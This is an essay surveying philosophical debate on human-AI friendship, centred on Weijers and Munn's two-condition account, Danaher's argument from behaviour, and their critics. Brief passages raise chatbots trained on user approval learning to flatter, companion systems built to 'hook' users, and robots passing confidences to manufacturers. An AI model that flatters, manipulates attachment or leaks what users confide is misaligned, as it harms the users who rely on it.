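# Dan Weijers and Nick Munn on Robot Friendship: Their Position, Its Rivals and Its Critics

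## Weijers and Munn's account of friendship and the cases behind it

Robot friendship is friendship between a person and an artificial agent, whether a physical robot or a chatbot. Dan Weijers and Nick Munn, philosophers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, argue that such friendships are possible, probably exist already, and can be good. Weijers specialises in wellbeing, hedonism and the ethics of new technologies, according to Weijers's *Curriculum Vitae*. Munn works on virtual worlds and the exclusion of young people from democracy, according to the University of Waikato profile *Nick Munn*.

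Most philosophical writing on friendship starts from the three kinds Aristotle distinguished in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Friends of utility are useful to each other, friends of pleasure enjoy each other, and friends of virtue value each other's good character. Many commentators count only virtue friendship as real friendship, since in the other two each person seems to want the benefit rather than the friend. Aristotle thought virtue friendship was very rare, because it takes two people of good character, a shared interest in becoming better, and a long time.

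Modern accounts usually set a less lofty standard. Bennett Helm, who surveyed the literature for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, reports that most of them describe friendship as a relationship of mutual caring, and that caring involves emotion, such as joy at a friend's successes and frustration at their failures. A chatbot can be useful or fun, but the requirement of caring is a problem for it. Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson hold that an AI can only mimic admiration for a person, which leaves an "as-if friendship" at best, and Maartje de Graaf holds that people may sense reciprocity in a robot that has none.

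### The argument from feeling

These doubts rest on the assumption that friends must feel love, care or similar emotions for each other. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) call this the appropriate sentimentality criterion. They oppose the following argument.

1. Friendship requires the appropriate sentiments.
2. An AI cannot have those sentiments.
3. So an AI cannot be a friend.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in robot friendship has to reject one of them. The second premise has a weak version, that existing AI systems lack the sentiments, and a strong version, that no AI could ever have them because an AI is the wrong kind of thing to be glad or sad about anyone. The philosopher Alexis Elder takes the weaker position. Elder accepts that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, could value a person as a friend does, and denies only that the fairly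 simple robots of the 2010s could.

One could attack the second premise, but the attack is unlikely to settle much. Better AI might one day refute the weak version and leave the strong one standing, because the strong one depends on what minds can be made of and on how anyone could tell that another being really feels something. Weijers and Munn themselves find it plausible that AI will eventually have feelings. They expect many readers never to agree. So they deny the first premise. If friends need not feel anything in particular for each other, it makes no difference whether AI lacks feelings for now or for good, and both versions of the argument fail together. (John Danaher, the other prominent defender of robot friendship, relies on the thought that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of a friend's inner life.)

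The drawback of this move is that it also commits them to a claim about people. If feeling is unnecessary in a chatbot friend, it is unnecessary in a human one. Most of their cases are therefore about humans, or at least creatures with ordinary minds.

### Shelly and Sam, depersonalisation, and Spot

In one of Weijers and Munn's cases, Shelly and Sam wish their friend Charlie equally well. When Charlie succeeds, Shelly feels far more joy than Sam, simply because Shelly is a very emotional person. Sam might even want Charlie's success more but feel less about it, because of depression or a stressful month. When someone Charlie loves dies, Shelly is distraught enough to need looking after too, and Sam turns up and helps. Weijers and Munn add that a moving soundtrack can bring people to tears over fictional characters, and that nobody thinks playing the right music while thinking of a friend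 makes someone a better friend.

These examples show that the strength of a friendship doesn't always match the amount of feeling in it. But since Sam does feel some joy, they don't show that a friend could feel nothing. A defender of the criterion can accept everything about Shelly and Sam and still insist that friendship requires a minimum amount of feeling.

Weijers and Munn next try to remove the minimum. Feelings of care tend to produce caring intentions, which tend to produce caring behaviour. Perhaps people value the feelings only because of what they usually lead to, in which case the feelings are a proxy, a sign that what matters is probably present. Fröding and Peterson would deny this, since on their view valuing a friend for the friend's own sake partly consists in feeling something. Weijers and Munn reply by asking why the missing feeling should matter if someone believes you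 to be valuable for your own sake. They admit that you might be dismayed to learn it was missing, but they attribute the dismay to your expecting such feelings, which nearly all human friends have. This explains the dismay but doesn't show that it is misplaced, so their argument depends largely on two further cases.

The first case is a real condition, depersonalisation disorder, which makes people feel detached from reality and often leaves them unable to feel love. Weijers and Munn quote a person who had recovered and who remembered loving family members but knowing this only "academically". If friendship requires feeling, people with the disorder cannot be anyone's friend. Weijers and Munn think those people would reject this conclusion, and that everyone else should too.

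But the case also gives some support to the view that friendship requires feelings. The same person said that valued relationships "lose their essential quality" during the illness, which sounds like losing something important rather than just a sign of something that was still there. A defender of feeling can also weaken the criterion slightly and require only that friends be capable of the feelings or have had them at some point. That would include someone who falls ill in the middle of a long friendship but still exclude a chatbot.

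Weijers and Munn answer that retreat with the case of Spot, an intelligent alien who has beliefs and desires but is incapable of friendship's usual feelings. (Spot is modelled on Spock from *Star Trek*, who in one episode asks a human to stand by him at his wedding, as a groom traditionally asks his closest friends to do.) You and Spot share many good times, come to want the best for each other and make sacrifices for each other. You ask Spot to stand beside you at an important ceremony. Hamish, a human friend, objects that Spot's lack of feeling disqualifies Spot. But Hamish, who has all the right feelings, repeatedly failed to support you when you needed it, while Spot always did. Weijers and Munn conclude that the criterion requiring such feelings should be dropped and that Spot should keep the place at the ceremony.

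The contrast with Hamish makes the example more persuasive than it should be, because Hamish being a poor friend does not make Spot a good one. The intuition that Spot is a good friend has to hold without Hamish in the story, and for most people it probably does. But Spot has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, and can make sacrifices, which presupposes having something to lose. The example therefore gives good reason to think that a friend can lack warm feelings, but much less reason to think that a friend can lack an inner life or interests altogether. Whether an AI can even intend anything good for a person is a separate dispute.

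### The two-condition account

On Weijers and Munn's account, friendship requires caring but not feeling. They count a relationship as a friendship if and only if it has both of the following features.

1. **Mutual positive intentions.** Each party wants good things for the other and thinks that bringing them about is worthwhile.
2. **A preponderance of rewarding interactions.** For each party, the rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the rest.

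Weijers and Munn describe a positive intention as a conative state, a state of wanting, which need not come with any particular emotion. They use "rewarding" in a deliberately broad sense. Some people look to their friends for fun, some for practical help and some for moral or intellectual growth. Any of these counts as rewarding, so the second condition covers all three of Aristotle's kinds of friendship.

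An Aristotelian might object that this lowers the standard for friendship until machines can meet it, since skeptics never denied that an AI can supply pleasure or utility. Weijers and Munn reply that their first condition demands real goodwill on both sides, which a merely useful relationship may lack, and that the Aristotelian standard excludes far too many people. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, give the example of a child who calls another child a friend because they have fun together. It would be odd to correct the child. Almost all adults fall short of full virtue, so they too would have no true friends if virtue were the test.

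Friendship on this account comes in degrees. Once a relationship meets both conditions, its strength depends on how strong the good intentions are and how numerous and intense the rewarding interactions have been. In the notes to their slides for *Human-AI Friendship*, from the conference talk behind the 2022 chapter, Weijers and Munn define a best friend as the friend with whom one has the most net positive interactions. They count both duration and intensity, since a long hike together may bring a longer but milder reward than a sudden insight over coffee. That formula leaves out intentions and favours volume. Someone you chat with pleasantly every day would in time outrank a friend you see twice a year and would trust with your children. The chapter's version is better because it also counts intentions, although Weijers and Munn offer no rule for weighing a strong intention against a long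 run of good conversations.

Two cases show what each condition is for. A con artist spends months being delightful company to someone to prepare for a theft. The victim finds their interactions rewarding and believes they are friends, but they are not, because only the victim has goodwill toward the other. This is true even if the con artist feels sorry for the victim, because a person who ranks your welfare low enough to rob you does not have a positive intention toward you in the required sense. Weijers and Munn take this as further evidence that feelings are a poor guide.

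The other case concerns two colleagues who, as humanists, wish all human beings well, including each other. They meet several times to discuss science fiction, but neither enjoys the conversations (Weijers and Munn suggest that one prefers *Star Wars* and the other *Star Trek*), so they decide not to see each other outside work. They have mutual positive intentions but lack a preponderance of rewarding interactions, so they are not friends.

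The con artist case raises some difficulty for the earlier argument about proxies. Suppose the con artist dies a week before the planned theft. The victim has enjoyed months of good company and lost nothing, yet on the two-condition account the pair were never friends. That seems right, but it means that what goes on in a friend's mind matters apart from any behaviour it leads to. Someone who thinks friendship requires feeling can then ask why wanting matters in this way if feeling doesn't. The case of Spot partly answers that question, but it isn't enough to claim that feelings merely predict good behaviour.

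### From online friends to AI friends

Munn and Weijers first wrote their definition of friendship for humans who know each other only online, in the 2021 paper *Good friendships improve our lives. But can virtual friendships be good?* The subject was pressing during the COVID-19 lockdowns. They rejected two supposed requirements for friendship, physical presence and complete authenticity. Physical presence isn't required, since some pen pals were surely good friends without ever meeting. As for authenticity, Fröding and Peterson had argued in 2012 that people who meet only online know just a fragment of each other and so befriend someone who does not exist. Munn and Weijers answered that very few people are completely honest even with themselves, so this standard would rule out most in-person friendships too. They proposed instead that friendship needs a clear majority of positive interactions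 between parties with positive intentions toward each other.

In their 2022 chapter, Weijers and Munn applied this definition to AI and added the case against sentiment. They interpreted its key terms functionally, by what a state does rather than what it is made of or feels like. An AI that has your good among its goals counts as having a positive intention toward you, and one that learns from your approval counts as finding the exchange rewarding. Citing reports from users of the companion chatbot Replika, they concluded that human-AI friendship was "a current reality".

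Munn and Weijers are a little more cautious in their 2023 conference paper, which also covers more ground. They call the account "sentiment-neutral" and defend it against several objections besides the one about feeling, including that people and AI are too unequal to be friends. They say such friendship "probably is now" possible and certainly could be in future. They are more hesitant still in their slides for *Can we be friends with AI?*, where they put "Maybe?" beside the question of whether the AI of the day had the capacity for friendship and "Yes" beside near-future and hypothetical AI.

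The wording of the second condition also changed between these papers. In 2021 and 2023 it required a clear majority of good interactions, which suggests counting them. In 2022 Weijers and Munn also wrote of a clear positive net balance, which suggests adding up the value of the interactions. Two people who have had three pleasant lunches and one ruinous quarrel would meet the majority requirement but may well not have a positive balance. The net balance looks like the better reading, because the account already holds that the strength of a friendship partly depends on the strength of its interactions.

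In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, a chapter in the *Oxford Intersections* series, Munn and Weijers (2025) propose what they now call a flexible conception of friendship. They reject four objections: that people cannot see an AI as a friend, that the inequality makes these friendships bad, that AI lacks the capacity for friendship, and that AI friends displace more valuable human ones. They argue that such friendships can be valuable in some current contexts and many future ones, for instance by giving people the experience of emotional support. The chapter also discusses practical worries about how these friendships might spread, and the responsibilities that governments and companies might then have.

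Weijers's list of *Publications* includes an earlier joint article on that last theme, from 2022, about what companies owe users when they shut down a "digital friend". Weijers and Munn's newest chapter, *AI companions* (2027), discusses future risks and benefits for well-being. In a talk in July 2026, Munn (2026) sorted the ways one can be optimistic or pessimistic about the subject, since a person might be optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its regulation. The definition has not changed. Weijers (2025) used the same two conditions in *Captive friends*, a talk given in December 2025, and called them a "low-bar" definition.

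### Is the bar too low?

Alexander Prvulovich (2025) calls the account "so permissive as to be implausible" in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, the winning essay in that year's Bernard Williams Essay Competition at Oxford. Prvulovich begins by requiring that a theory of friendship not count an obsessive fan and a celebrity as friends, or Othello and Iago. Weijers and Munn's account meets this requirement, because Iago is a con artist with a different aim, and a celebrity who has never heard of the fan has no intentions toward the fan in particular. Prvulovich thinks the account goes wrong with more ordinary relationships.

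A kind nurse and a patient, or a good teacher and a student, can seem to meet the two conditions, but that alone hardly makes them friends. The nurse wants the patient to get well and acts on it, the patient wishes the nurse well in return, and both enjoy their conversations. Prvulovich uses the example against the proxy argument in particular. If people wanted only caring intentions and caring behaviour from a friend's feelings, the nurse would already have supplied both.

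Weijers and Munn could accept the result and say that nurse and patient are friends to a small degree. They cannot easily exclude the pair because the nurse has a professional duty to look after the patient, since they argued in 2023 that even radical inequality is no bar to friendship. Their examples were friendships between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities and, more tentatively, between people and dogs. They had been less accepting of inequality in 2021, when they called the teacher-student relationship "explicitly unequal" while explaining why teenagers meet adults as equals more easily online. The appeal to degrees is also of limited help, because a devoted nurse who sees a patient every day for a year would score higher than many people's actual friends.

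The 2023 version of the story about the two colleagues suggests part of a better reply. They are not friends because they do not enjoy each other's company "in personal settings". If the rewarding interactions had to take place in personal settings, the nurse on the ward would not count as the patient's friend, but would if the two began meeting for coffee after the patient's discharge. That matches how people talk. But the restriction appears only in the example, and adding it to the definition would raise the awkward question of whether a chatbot could qualify as a friend if it meets its user only in the course of a service the user may be paying for.

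Prvulovich next objects that general goodwill is not enough for friendship, because part of what people value in a friend's good intentions is being singled out and given a special place in the friend's world. The case of the humanist colleagues shows that Weijers and Munn do not require this, since wishing well to all of humanity satisfies their first condition. On their account, the two colleagues would have been friends if they had enjoyed talking about science fiction, even if each cared just as much about every stranger.

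The papers from 2021 to 2023 contain only part of a reply. Stronger intentions make for stronger friendships, so universal goodwill might produce only a weak one. Priority also plays some part, since the con artist fails as a friend because the victim's welfare ranks so low. But a saint could wish everyone well very strongly and rank nobody low, without giving anyone a special place in the saint's life. Weijers and Munn could add a requirement of partiality without bringing feelings back, since Spot could put you ahead of others. This would be a sensible amendment, though an AI system that wishes all of its users equally well would no longer qualify.

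The last objection concerns deception. Prvulovich argues that because the account does not require authenticity, it counts as a friend someone who lies to you or coerces you for your own good, and even someone who mistakes you for another person, as long as they have some minimal goodwill toward you as you really are.

Weijers and Munn responded to the problem of lying in 2021 by contrasting a lie told to protect a surprise party with the lie of a house-sitter who promises to be reliable while planning a wild party in your home. In their view, only the second threatens the friendship, because it is malicious. The same paper allows a friendship to be inauthentic only if this does not lead to more negative interactions or to negative intentions, a point they repeated in 2023. This deals well with small, kind lies, but the surprise party is an easy case because the lie lasts a few days and the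 friend is glad of it afterwards. Someone who hides a diagnosis from you for years, out of real concern, also has good intentions, and if you never find out, your time together may remain pleasant, in which case both conditions hold. Coercion is somewhat easier to exclude, since people seldom find it rewarding.

Weijers gave a more general defence in a 2025 talk. Replying to a different objection, that friends must be free to leave each other, Weijers suggested that critics often confuse "not friends" with "bad friends", meaning friends who have bad consequences. The person who hides the diagnosis would then be a friend, though a bad one in this respect. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with the nurse, who is a good nurse rather than a bad friend, or with mistaken identity. Munn and Weijers said in 2021 that not knowing everything about a friend is harmless as long as the intentions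 are good, but they meant gaps in knowledge, and being wrong about who the friend is seems a different kind of error.

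## John Danaher's argument from behaviour

Weijers and Munn allow for AI friends by setting a lower standard for friendship. John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway in Ireland, tries to reach the same result while keeping Aristotle's standard. Danaher (2019) argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* that people can reasonably regard robots as virtue friends. He mentions that the paper began as a popular blog post. He also set out the early form of the argument in a 2017 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

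### Four conditions and two kinds of obstacle

Danaher takes virtue friendship to impose four conditions.

1. **Mutuality.** The friends share values and interests. The 2019 definition, which Prescott and Robillard (2021), in *Are friends electric?*, quote, adds that they wish each other well and admire each other.
2. **Authenticity.** They present themselves as they are and don't manipulate each other.
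3. **Equality.** They are on an equal footing, and neither feels superior.
4. **Diversity.** They interact in a varied range of circumstances. Two people who meet only to play tennis learn little about each other's values.

Equality and diversity pose technical obstacles, because they concern what a robot can do and where it can go. The obstacles to mutuality and authenticity are metaphysical, since a robot with no inner life seems to have no values to share and no true self to present.

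None of Danaher's four conditions mentions good character, which is odd in an account of virtue friendship. He therefore keeps most of Aristotle's standard, but not all of it. In *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, Constantinescu and colleagues (2022) argue that a robot cannot be a virtue friend because it is not a moral agent, someone who can act well or badly and deserve praise or blame for it. A robot could meet all four conditions and still face this objection.

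Danaher responds to the technical obstacles by pointing out how badly human friends meet the same conditions. He is less dexterous than some of his closest friends, less sociable than most of them, and sees them only in certain settings. If human friendship needs only imperfect equality and diversity, robots should not have to do better. They already surpass people in some respects and fall short in others, and a drone could "accompany us across pretty much any life experience".

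Ryland (2021), in *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, replies that an iPhone would pass too. It stores more than its owner can remember, it can't make art, and it goes everywhere with its owner. Ryland also thinks accompanying someone is too passive, since people want a friend to join in. That seems right about the drone, which can follow you up a mountain without taking part in the climb. Danaher seems to have had this fuller standard in mind when he conceded that robots would for the time being have "narrow domains of competence". A World Economic Forum article (2021) likewise described a robot that met Aristotle's criteria as a considerable way off.

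This concession is out of date for conversation. By late 2026 a general-purpose chatbot can discuss almost anything, return to a subject from weeks earlier and carry out long tasks on a computer. Robots with bodies have advanced less, and none can yet spend an ordinary day out with someone as a human friend would. The diversity obstacle has therefore mostly gone for friendships based on conversation, but it remains for those built on doing things together. Equality of ability has become harder to judge, because the best systems now know far more than any user but still make some mistakes that a child would not. If feeling inferior to a friend spoils equality, better AI could make the equality condition harder to meet.

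### What consistent behaviour establishes

Progress of this kind doesn't touch mutuality and authenticity directly. For these, Danaher relies on the following argument.

1. Nobody has direct access to a friend's inner life. People judge that a friend shares their values, and is sincere, from what the friend says and does.
2. In human friendship, consistent behaviour of the right kind is enough for that judgement, provided the friend rarely does anything that suggests ulterior interests.
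3. Robots can behave, or will be able to behave, with the same consistency.
4. It would be arbitrary to demand more of robots than of humans.
5. So people may reasonably judge that a robot meets the two conditions.

Weijers and Munn describe Danaher's argument differently in their 2022 chapter. They say he defends robot friendship by arguing that AI will develop the appropriate sentiments, and that he takes R2-D2 and other *Star Wars* droids as examples of machines with feelings. Klingsheim, Prvulovich and Coggins, whose objections come below, all treat him as arguing from performance.

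Danaher's own words support the critics. In the IEET essay, he distinguishes two replies to the skeptic: that robots may become conscious later (the "future possibility" route), and that convincing performance is enough. He defends the second at length and says he is never convinced by the insistence on a real inner life. He takes the same line in a passage of the 2019 paper that Ryland quotes, where he reduces mutuality and authenticity to the fact that "people engage in certain consistent performances". His argument doesn't depend on a forecast that machines will come to feel, though Weijers and Munn's reading is understandable, since anyone who accepts behaviour as a good enough sign of feeling will probably credit R2-D2 with feelings.

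Danaher's appeal to performance is also ambiguous. In 2017 he wrote that all that matters is for robots to perform so that "we think they are satisfying those conditions", which suggests that the behaviour is the friendship. In the 2019 abstract he says more modestly that considering robots our virtue friends is "philosophically reasonable". This claim fits the view he named ethical behaviourism in a 2020 paper, *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. On that view, a robot that behaves roughly like beings with significant moral status can have that status too, on the ground that behaviour is sufficient evidence for it. The modest version is easier to defend but establishes less, because a person could reasonably call a robot a friend and still be wrong.

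### If robots cannot be virtue friends

Danaher also argues that, even if readers reject this argument, robots can still be friends of utility or pleasure. In 2017 he called this the more important reply. His example is Boomer, a bomb disposal robot destroyed in Iraq. Soldiers gave it a funeral with a 21-gun salute because it had saved their lives many times. He argues that such relationships have value and can be one-sided.

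The last point makes the fallback more permissive than Weijers and Munn's "low bar". They require goodwill on both sides, so the soldiers' devotion to Boomer would not be friendship unless Boomer's goals also included the soldiers' good. Fröding and Peterson object that even in the lesser kinds of friendship, you find a friend useful or pleasant because you love the friend. It might be clearer to say that Boomer mattered to the soldiers, without calling Boomer a friend.

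Danaher also argues that robots can support friendships between people. Two people struggle to meet as equals when one depends on the other for physical care. A robot that took over some of the care could let them be friends again, as part of a more equal group of three. He adds, more speculatively, that treating robots as if they were human may train people's empathy for each other. The care example is the better one, and it doesn't require anyone to be friends with the robot.

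### How the two positions differ

Danaher does give the same reply as Weijers and Munn to the complaint that a robot is only programmed to be friendly. On this view, the robot is like a person ordered to be your friend and unable to refuse. Weijers and Munn answer that genes and upbringing program humans too, and that nobody chooses to prefer smiles to frowns. In an essay extracted in Hot Air's *Let's embrace robot relationships* (2018), Danaher makes the same argument about evolution and culture. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a programmed preference can never be one's own. It helps less if the worry is about who did the programming, since a company that programs a robot friend may charge a monthly fee for it.

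Weijers and Munn require actual good intentions, though only in the functional sense, whereas Danaher requires behaviour that justifies ascribing the right attitudes. The two views differ on the con artist who dies before the planned theft. For Weijers and Munn, the con artist was never the victim's friend. On the modest reading of Danaher, the victim had good reason to believe in the friendship but was mistaken. On the stronger reading, friendship requires nothing beyond performance, so the two could have been virtue friends, which is hard to accept.

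Danaher keeps authenticity as a condition of friendship and holds that consistent performance satisfies it, while Weijers and Munn mostly do without it. Unlike Danaher, they require that the AI find the relationship rewarding.

In 2023 Munn and Weijers appeal to the fact that nobody can see into other minds, but they draw a bolder conclusion from it than Danaher does. They say that people can only guess at a human friend's intentions but could be sure that a programmed AI had only good ones. They would be right if developers could write a system's intentions into it line by line, but developers train current chatbots on huge amounts of text and feedback and cannot be sure what aims result. Danaher's more cautious reliance on observed behaviour suits these systems better.

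Ryland takes a position between the two. Ryland collects nine supposed requirements for friendship from the literature on Aristotle, including empathy, a shared life, honesty and special duties to one's friends. Ryland makes mutual goodwill the threshold for friendship and treats the others as optional components that strengthen it. A work friend who shares goodwill and after-work drinks with you is a weaker friend than an old friend who also shares empathy and loyalty with you, but both are real friends. On this view, robots of 2021 could be friends to some degree, though not best friends.

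Ryland, like Weijers and Munn, sets a low threshold for friendship and allows for degrees, but still measures it by largely Aristotelian features, as Danaher does. The threshold is the weak point. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* (Klingsheim 2025) reads Ryland as arguing that robots have goodwill because they are programmed to help people. The same is true of the voice assistant that Ryland uses against Danaher, which will talk about dinosaurs for as long as its owner likes. Yet Ryland does not count the assistant as a friend.

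Two other defenders of robot friendship give less weight to a machine's inner states. Prvulovich reports that Hendrik Kempt offers a pragmatic argument much like Danaher's and regards the philosophical dispute over the concept of friendship as largely irrelevant to people who see an AI as their friend. Nancy Jecker draws on African relational philosophy to argue that an AI can be a person through what it does in relationships, such as supporting others. Prvulovich objects that a bed also supports its owner but doesn't care about anyone.

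### Ala and Pia, actors, and coming out at work

Klingsheim's main objection is that Danaher confuses how people identify a friendship with what makes it one. In one example, Ala and Pia call each other friends, share interests and act as if they cared about each other. But Ala does all this only because Pia has high social status, and Ala hopes to gain status by association. Ala's behaviour is therefore misleading evidence of friendship.

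This defeats the claim that friendly behaviour is friendship. Danaher can still defend the modest version, that Pia reasonably takes Ala for a friend but happens to be wrong. Klingsheim replies that humans are known to be capable of friendly attitudes, and that when they lack them, their behaviour usually reveals this eventually. Current AI systems, Klingsheim says, are known to lack such attitudes but behave in a friendly way regardless. Friendly behaviour is therefore good evidence of friendly attitudes in humans but poor evidence of them in current AI systems, so treating the two differently is not arbitrary.

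An example in Danaher's later work supports Klingsheim here. His 2023 paper *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* discusses people with locked-in syndrome, whose minds are difficult to access, and remarks that many people are willing to presume that humans have minds whatever the evidence suggests. If that presumption is sound, people consider what kind of being they are dealing with as well as how it behaves.

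Weijers and Munn can agree with Klingsheim about Ala, who lacks the goodwill that their first condition demands. They are more vulnerable to the objection when they argue that caring feelings matter only because they lead to caring behaviour, and when they cite users who find a chatbot more reliably supportive than their human friends, since Pia also gets reliable support from Ala. They also need some reason to think that an AI has good intentions. If that reason is its behaviour, the difference between human and machine behaviour as evidence counts against them as well.

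Prvulovich makes a similar point with actors. A theatre audience knows it is watching actors, so it doesn't take their declarations of love for real, however good the acting. Likewise, someone who knows that a language model works by predicting likely next words from patterns in text shouldn't take its declarations of friendship for real. Prvulovich thinks such processes look like "the wrong materials" for feeling. With other people, we can at least infer their feelings by analogy from our own case.

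Chatbots are less like actors than the comparison suggests. An actor stops behaving lovingly when the play ends, so the actor fails Danaher's test of consistency once offstage behaviour is counted. The audience also knows that the actor has a life and feelings apart from the role. With a chatbot, people know about the mechanism instead. Brains have mechanisms too, so this knowledge discredits the chatbot's performance only if its mechanism couldn't produce the attitude in question. Still, Prvulovich is right that knowledge of the mechanism is relevant, and Danaher overlooks this when he claims that "all we ever have to go on is their performance".

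The comparison matters to Weijers and Munn only if it casts doubt on the chatbot's intentions. Their position doesn't require its feelings to be real, so a chatbot made of "the wrong materials" for feeling could still have a goal. Prvulovich doubts that an intention without consciousness is the kind people value in a friend, which shifts the dispute from behaviour to the nature of AI systems.

In *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Coggins (2025) criticises Danaher's argument using a source Danaher himself cites, Erving Goffman, the sociologist who compared everyday social life to the theatre. Coggins combines Danaher's argument with related work by Mark Coeckelbergh and others into a "performance account", on which being a friend amounts to playing one convincingly. On this account, hidden indifference should not disqualify a robot, because human friends also tell white lies and feign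 interest in dull stories. Coggins replies that the people Goffman describes also spend time backstage, where they stop performing, and that friendship begins there.

Coggins imagines a gay man who passes as straight at work because of past discrimination. He comes to trust one colleague and tells them he is gay. He cannot keep up the performance while telling them this, and telling them invites them into a friendship. Coggins concludes that friendship requires truthfully disclosing something from one's life, and that robots, which experience nothing, have no life to disclose.

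This is a persuasive reading of Goffman, and it shows that white lies between friends don't make the whole friendship a performance. The necessary condition is more doubtful, because two small children who play together every day may be friends without having confided anything. Munn and Weijers, who treat such children as real friends, would surely agree. The conclusion about robots also depends on the premise that they have no experiences. Goffman's sociology cannot establish that premise, and Danaher would ask how anyone knows it is true.

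Coggins has a stronger objection about secrets. The colleague in the story keeps the man's confidence, but Coggins says that robots almost always send what they learn to their manufacturers. This is a failure in behaviour, so it counts against a robot even by Danaher's standard. Weijers and Munn would have to ask whether a system that passes on a user's confidences wants what is good for that user.

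### Friendship between unequals

Danaher's answer on equality concerns abilities, but Ryland points out that friends can also be unequal in standing. Ryland imagines Ann, who has full legal and social rights, and Catherine, who lacks them because she belongs to an ostracised group or has dementia. It would be strange to call this "imperfect equality" on the grounds that each woman is better at some things. Robots differ from people in the same way, because they have no recognised rights. Danaher could use ethical behaviourism to reply that people ought to raise the status of a robot that behaves enough like them, but the inequality remains until they do.

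Munn and Weijers deny that inequality rules out friendship. In their view, a critic must explain why inequality would prevent friendship with AI but not between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities. They also rely on a thesis by C. Olbrey, which argues that friendship with dogs is possible even on Aristotle's view. They add that even if equality did matter, near-future AI would plausibly be at least our equal in knowledge, speed of learning and understanding of emotions.

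These cases show that friends need not have equal abilities. But a disabled friend or a dog can be hurt or neglected, and can gain from the friendship. A critic who thinks an AI has no welfare can cite this as the difference Munn and Weijers ask for. The appeal to near-future abilities doesn't answer that critic or Ryland's point about standing.

Klingsheim takes the objection about standing further. If an AI system did become capable of caring about people, it would be very like a person, and because companies would still be making and selling it, it would be a slave. Klingsheim imagines Anya, who buys an AI called Em for company. Em grows attached to Anya. Anya likes Em but wants a new car, so she decides to sell Em. The sale looks sinister because Em has the capacities that would make it a friend. Klingsheim argues that a friendship between owner and slave is badly compromised at best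 and may not be friendship at all.

Ownership is a serious problem for Danaher, because the better a robot meets his conditions, the worse it is to own it. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* describes Henrik Sætra's related view that love for a robot would be deficient because it rests on power, convenience and control. The problem is less serious for Weijers and Munn, because people buy and sell dogs and still count them as friends, and an AI with goals but no welfare would not suffer from being sold. The point about welfare weakens their comparison with disabled people and dogs, however, since those friends do have welfare.

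Klingsheim adds that companies have reason to build systems that "hook" their users in ways that harm their other relationships, as a possessive friend might. Danaher generally answers worries about ulterior motives by pointing out that human friends betray each other too. But a human friend may never do so, whereas a company has an interest from the start in keeping its customers.

Weijers took up part of this problem in *Captive friends*, arguing that when an AI cannot leave its user, its captivity can be bad for the user, the AI, the relationship and society, even if the AI is a friend. For instance, it can make the user a worse person. Weijers proposes that the law require companies to let an AI end a relationship after trying to fix the problem and warning the user. The user would lose only that instance of the product and could start again with another.

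## Skeptics on mutual care between a person and an AI

Even an AI that was free to leave its user would not be a friend if it had never cared about the user. Most skeptics about robot friendship think no current AI can care about anyone. Some recent critics add that a person who understands what an AI is can't care about it either, at least not the way friends care about each other.

### Can an AI wish someone well?

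Fröding and Peterson think that people may enjoy or learn from an "as-if friendship" with an AI. But Weijers and Munn report that Fröding and Peterson also think people shouldn't have friendly feelings for the machine, since it cannot return them. Prvulovich quotes Fröding and Peterson as placing reciprocity "beyond the reach of near-future AI systems". De Graaf likewise says that robots "genuinely lack mutuality and reciprocity", whatever bond people feel with them.

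In a blog post about robots in nursing homes, Elder illustrates what is missing with a choice between two lives. In one, named after the film *The Truman Show*, the people you take for friends are actors. They never exploit or betray you, but they don't care about you or enjoy your company, and you never find out. In the other, your friends are what they seem. Elder guesses that most people would choose the genuine friends. A commenter objected that the comparison is biased, since it would be irrational to turn down an extra that might have value. Elder replied that the preference fits other things people want from friends, such as the right motives, and that the simplest explanation is that we care whether others care about us.

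That seems right, but Weijers and Munn can agree with all of it. The actors neither wish you well nor find your company rewarding, so they meet neither condition of the two-condition account. To challenge that account, the example would need actors who want the best for you but feel nothing, and such actors would seem more like Spot than like frauds.

Elder doesn't think being artificial rules a robot out as a friend. When another commenter brought up Rachel, the android in *Blade Runner* who believes she is human, Elder answered that a being with experiences, motives and a point of view could be a real friend, because she would be a person. Elder had much simpler robots in mind, such as Paro, a robotic seal that keeps nursing-home residents company. A current chatbot can do far more than Paro, but fluent conversation doesn't settle whether it has experiences.

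Weijers and Munn reply that a system with a person's welfare among its goals already has positive intentions in the functional sense. They support this with functionalism, the theory that what makes something a desire is the job it does, and with multiple realisability, the claim that very different materials can do the same job. Their 2022 example is a parenting droid, a robot programmed to help a child develop well in body and mind. It works toward what is best for the child rather than simply doing what the child says, so they argue that it wants good things for the child even if it feels no love. They think Replika already has a modest version of this, because its makers designed it to benefit its users.

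They treat rewards the same way. Human brains have a reward mechanism that guides learning, and an AI can have one too. Replika users can rate the chatbot's comments or tell it what they liked, and the system can use this feedback to converse better. After years of good ratings, most of the chatbot's interactions could then count as rewarding for it.

These two claims are in tension. The parenting droid is a convincing example of goodwill because it will disappoint the child when it should. A chatbot that learns from approval learns to please, and people sometimes approve of flattery or bad advice. So the better ratings work as a reward, the more reason there is to suspect that the chatbot's goal is the user's approval and not the user's good. Human friends want approval too, and a developer could try to build in both goals. But someone would then have to find out what a particular system's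 goals are, and a company's statement that its product exists to help people isn't much evidence.

### Does programmed goodwill count?

One objection is that even if a chatbot has its user's welfare as a goal, its goodwill is only programmed, like that of a person ordered to be your friend. Weijers and Munn reply that genes and upbringing program people too.

The comparison with orders is weak. An order controls what people do but not what they want, so someone who befriends you under orders may privately dislike you. Programming, as Weijers and Munn understand it, creates the want itself. A parent's love for a newborn is a closer human comparison. Biology strongly influences that love, the parent hardly chooses it, and any other baby born to the same parent would have received it, yet people don't think less of it for those reasons.

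The parallel is weaker for friendship in particular. Genes and upbringing give people general tendencies, but people still come to like some of those they meet and drift away from others. A companion chatbot is well disposed to its user from the first message, whoever the user is. The company that runs the chatbot also keeps control of its goals and can change them in an update, whereas nobody can revise a friend's childhood.

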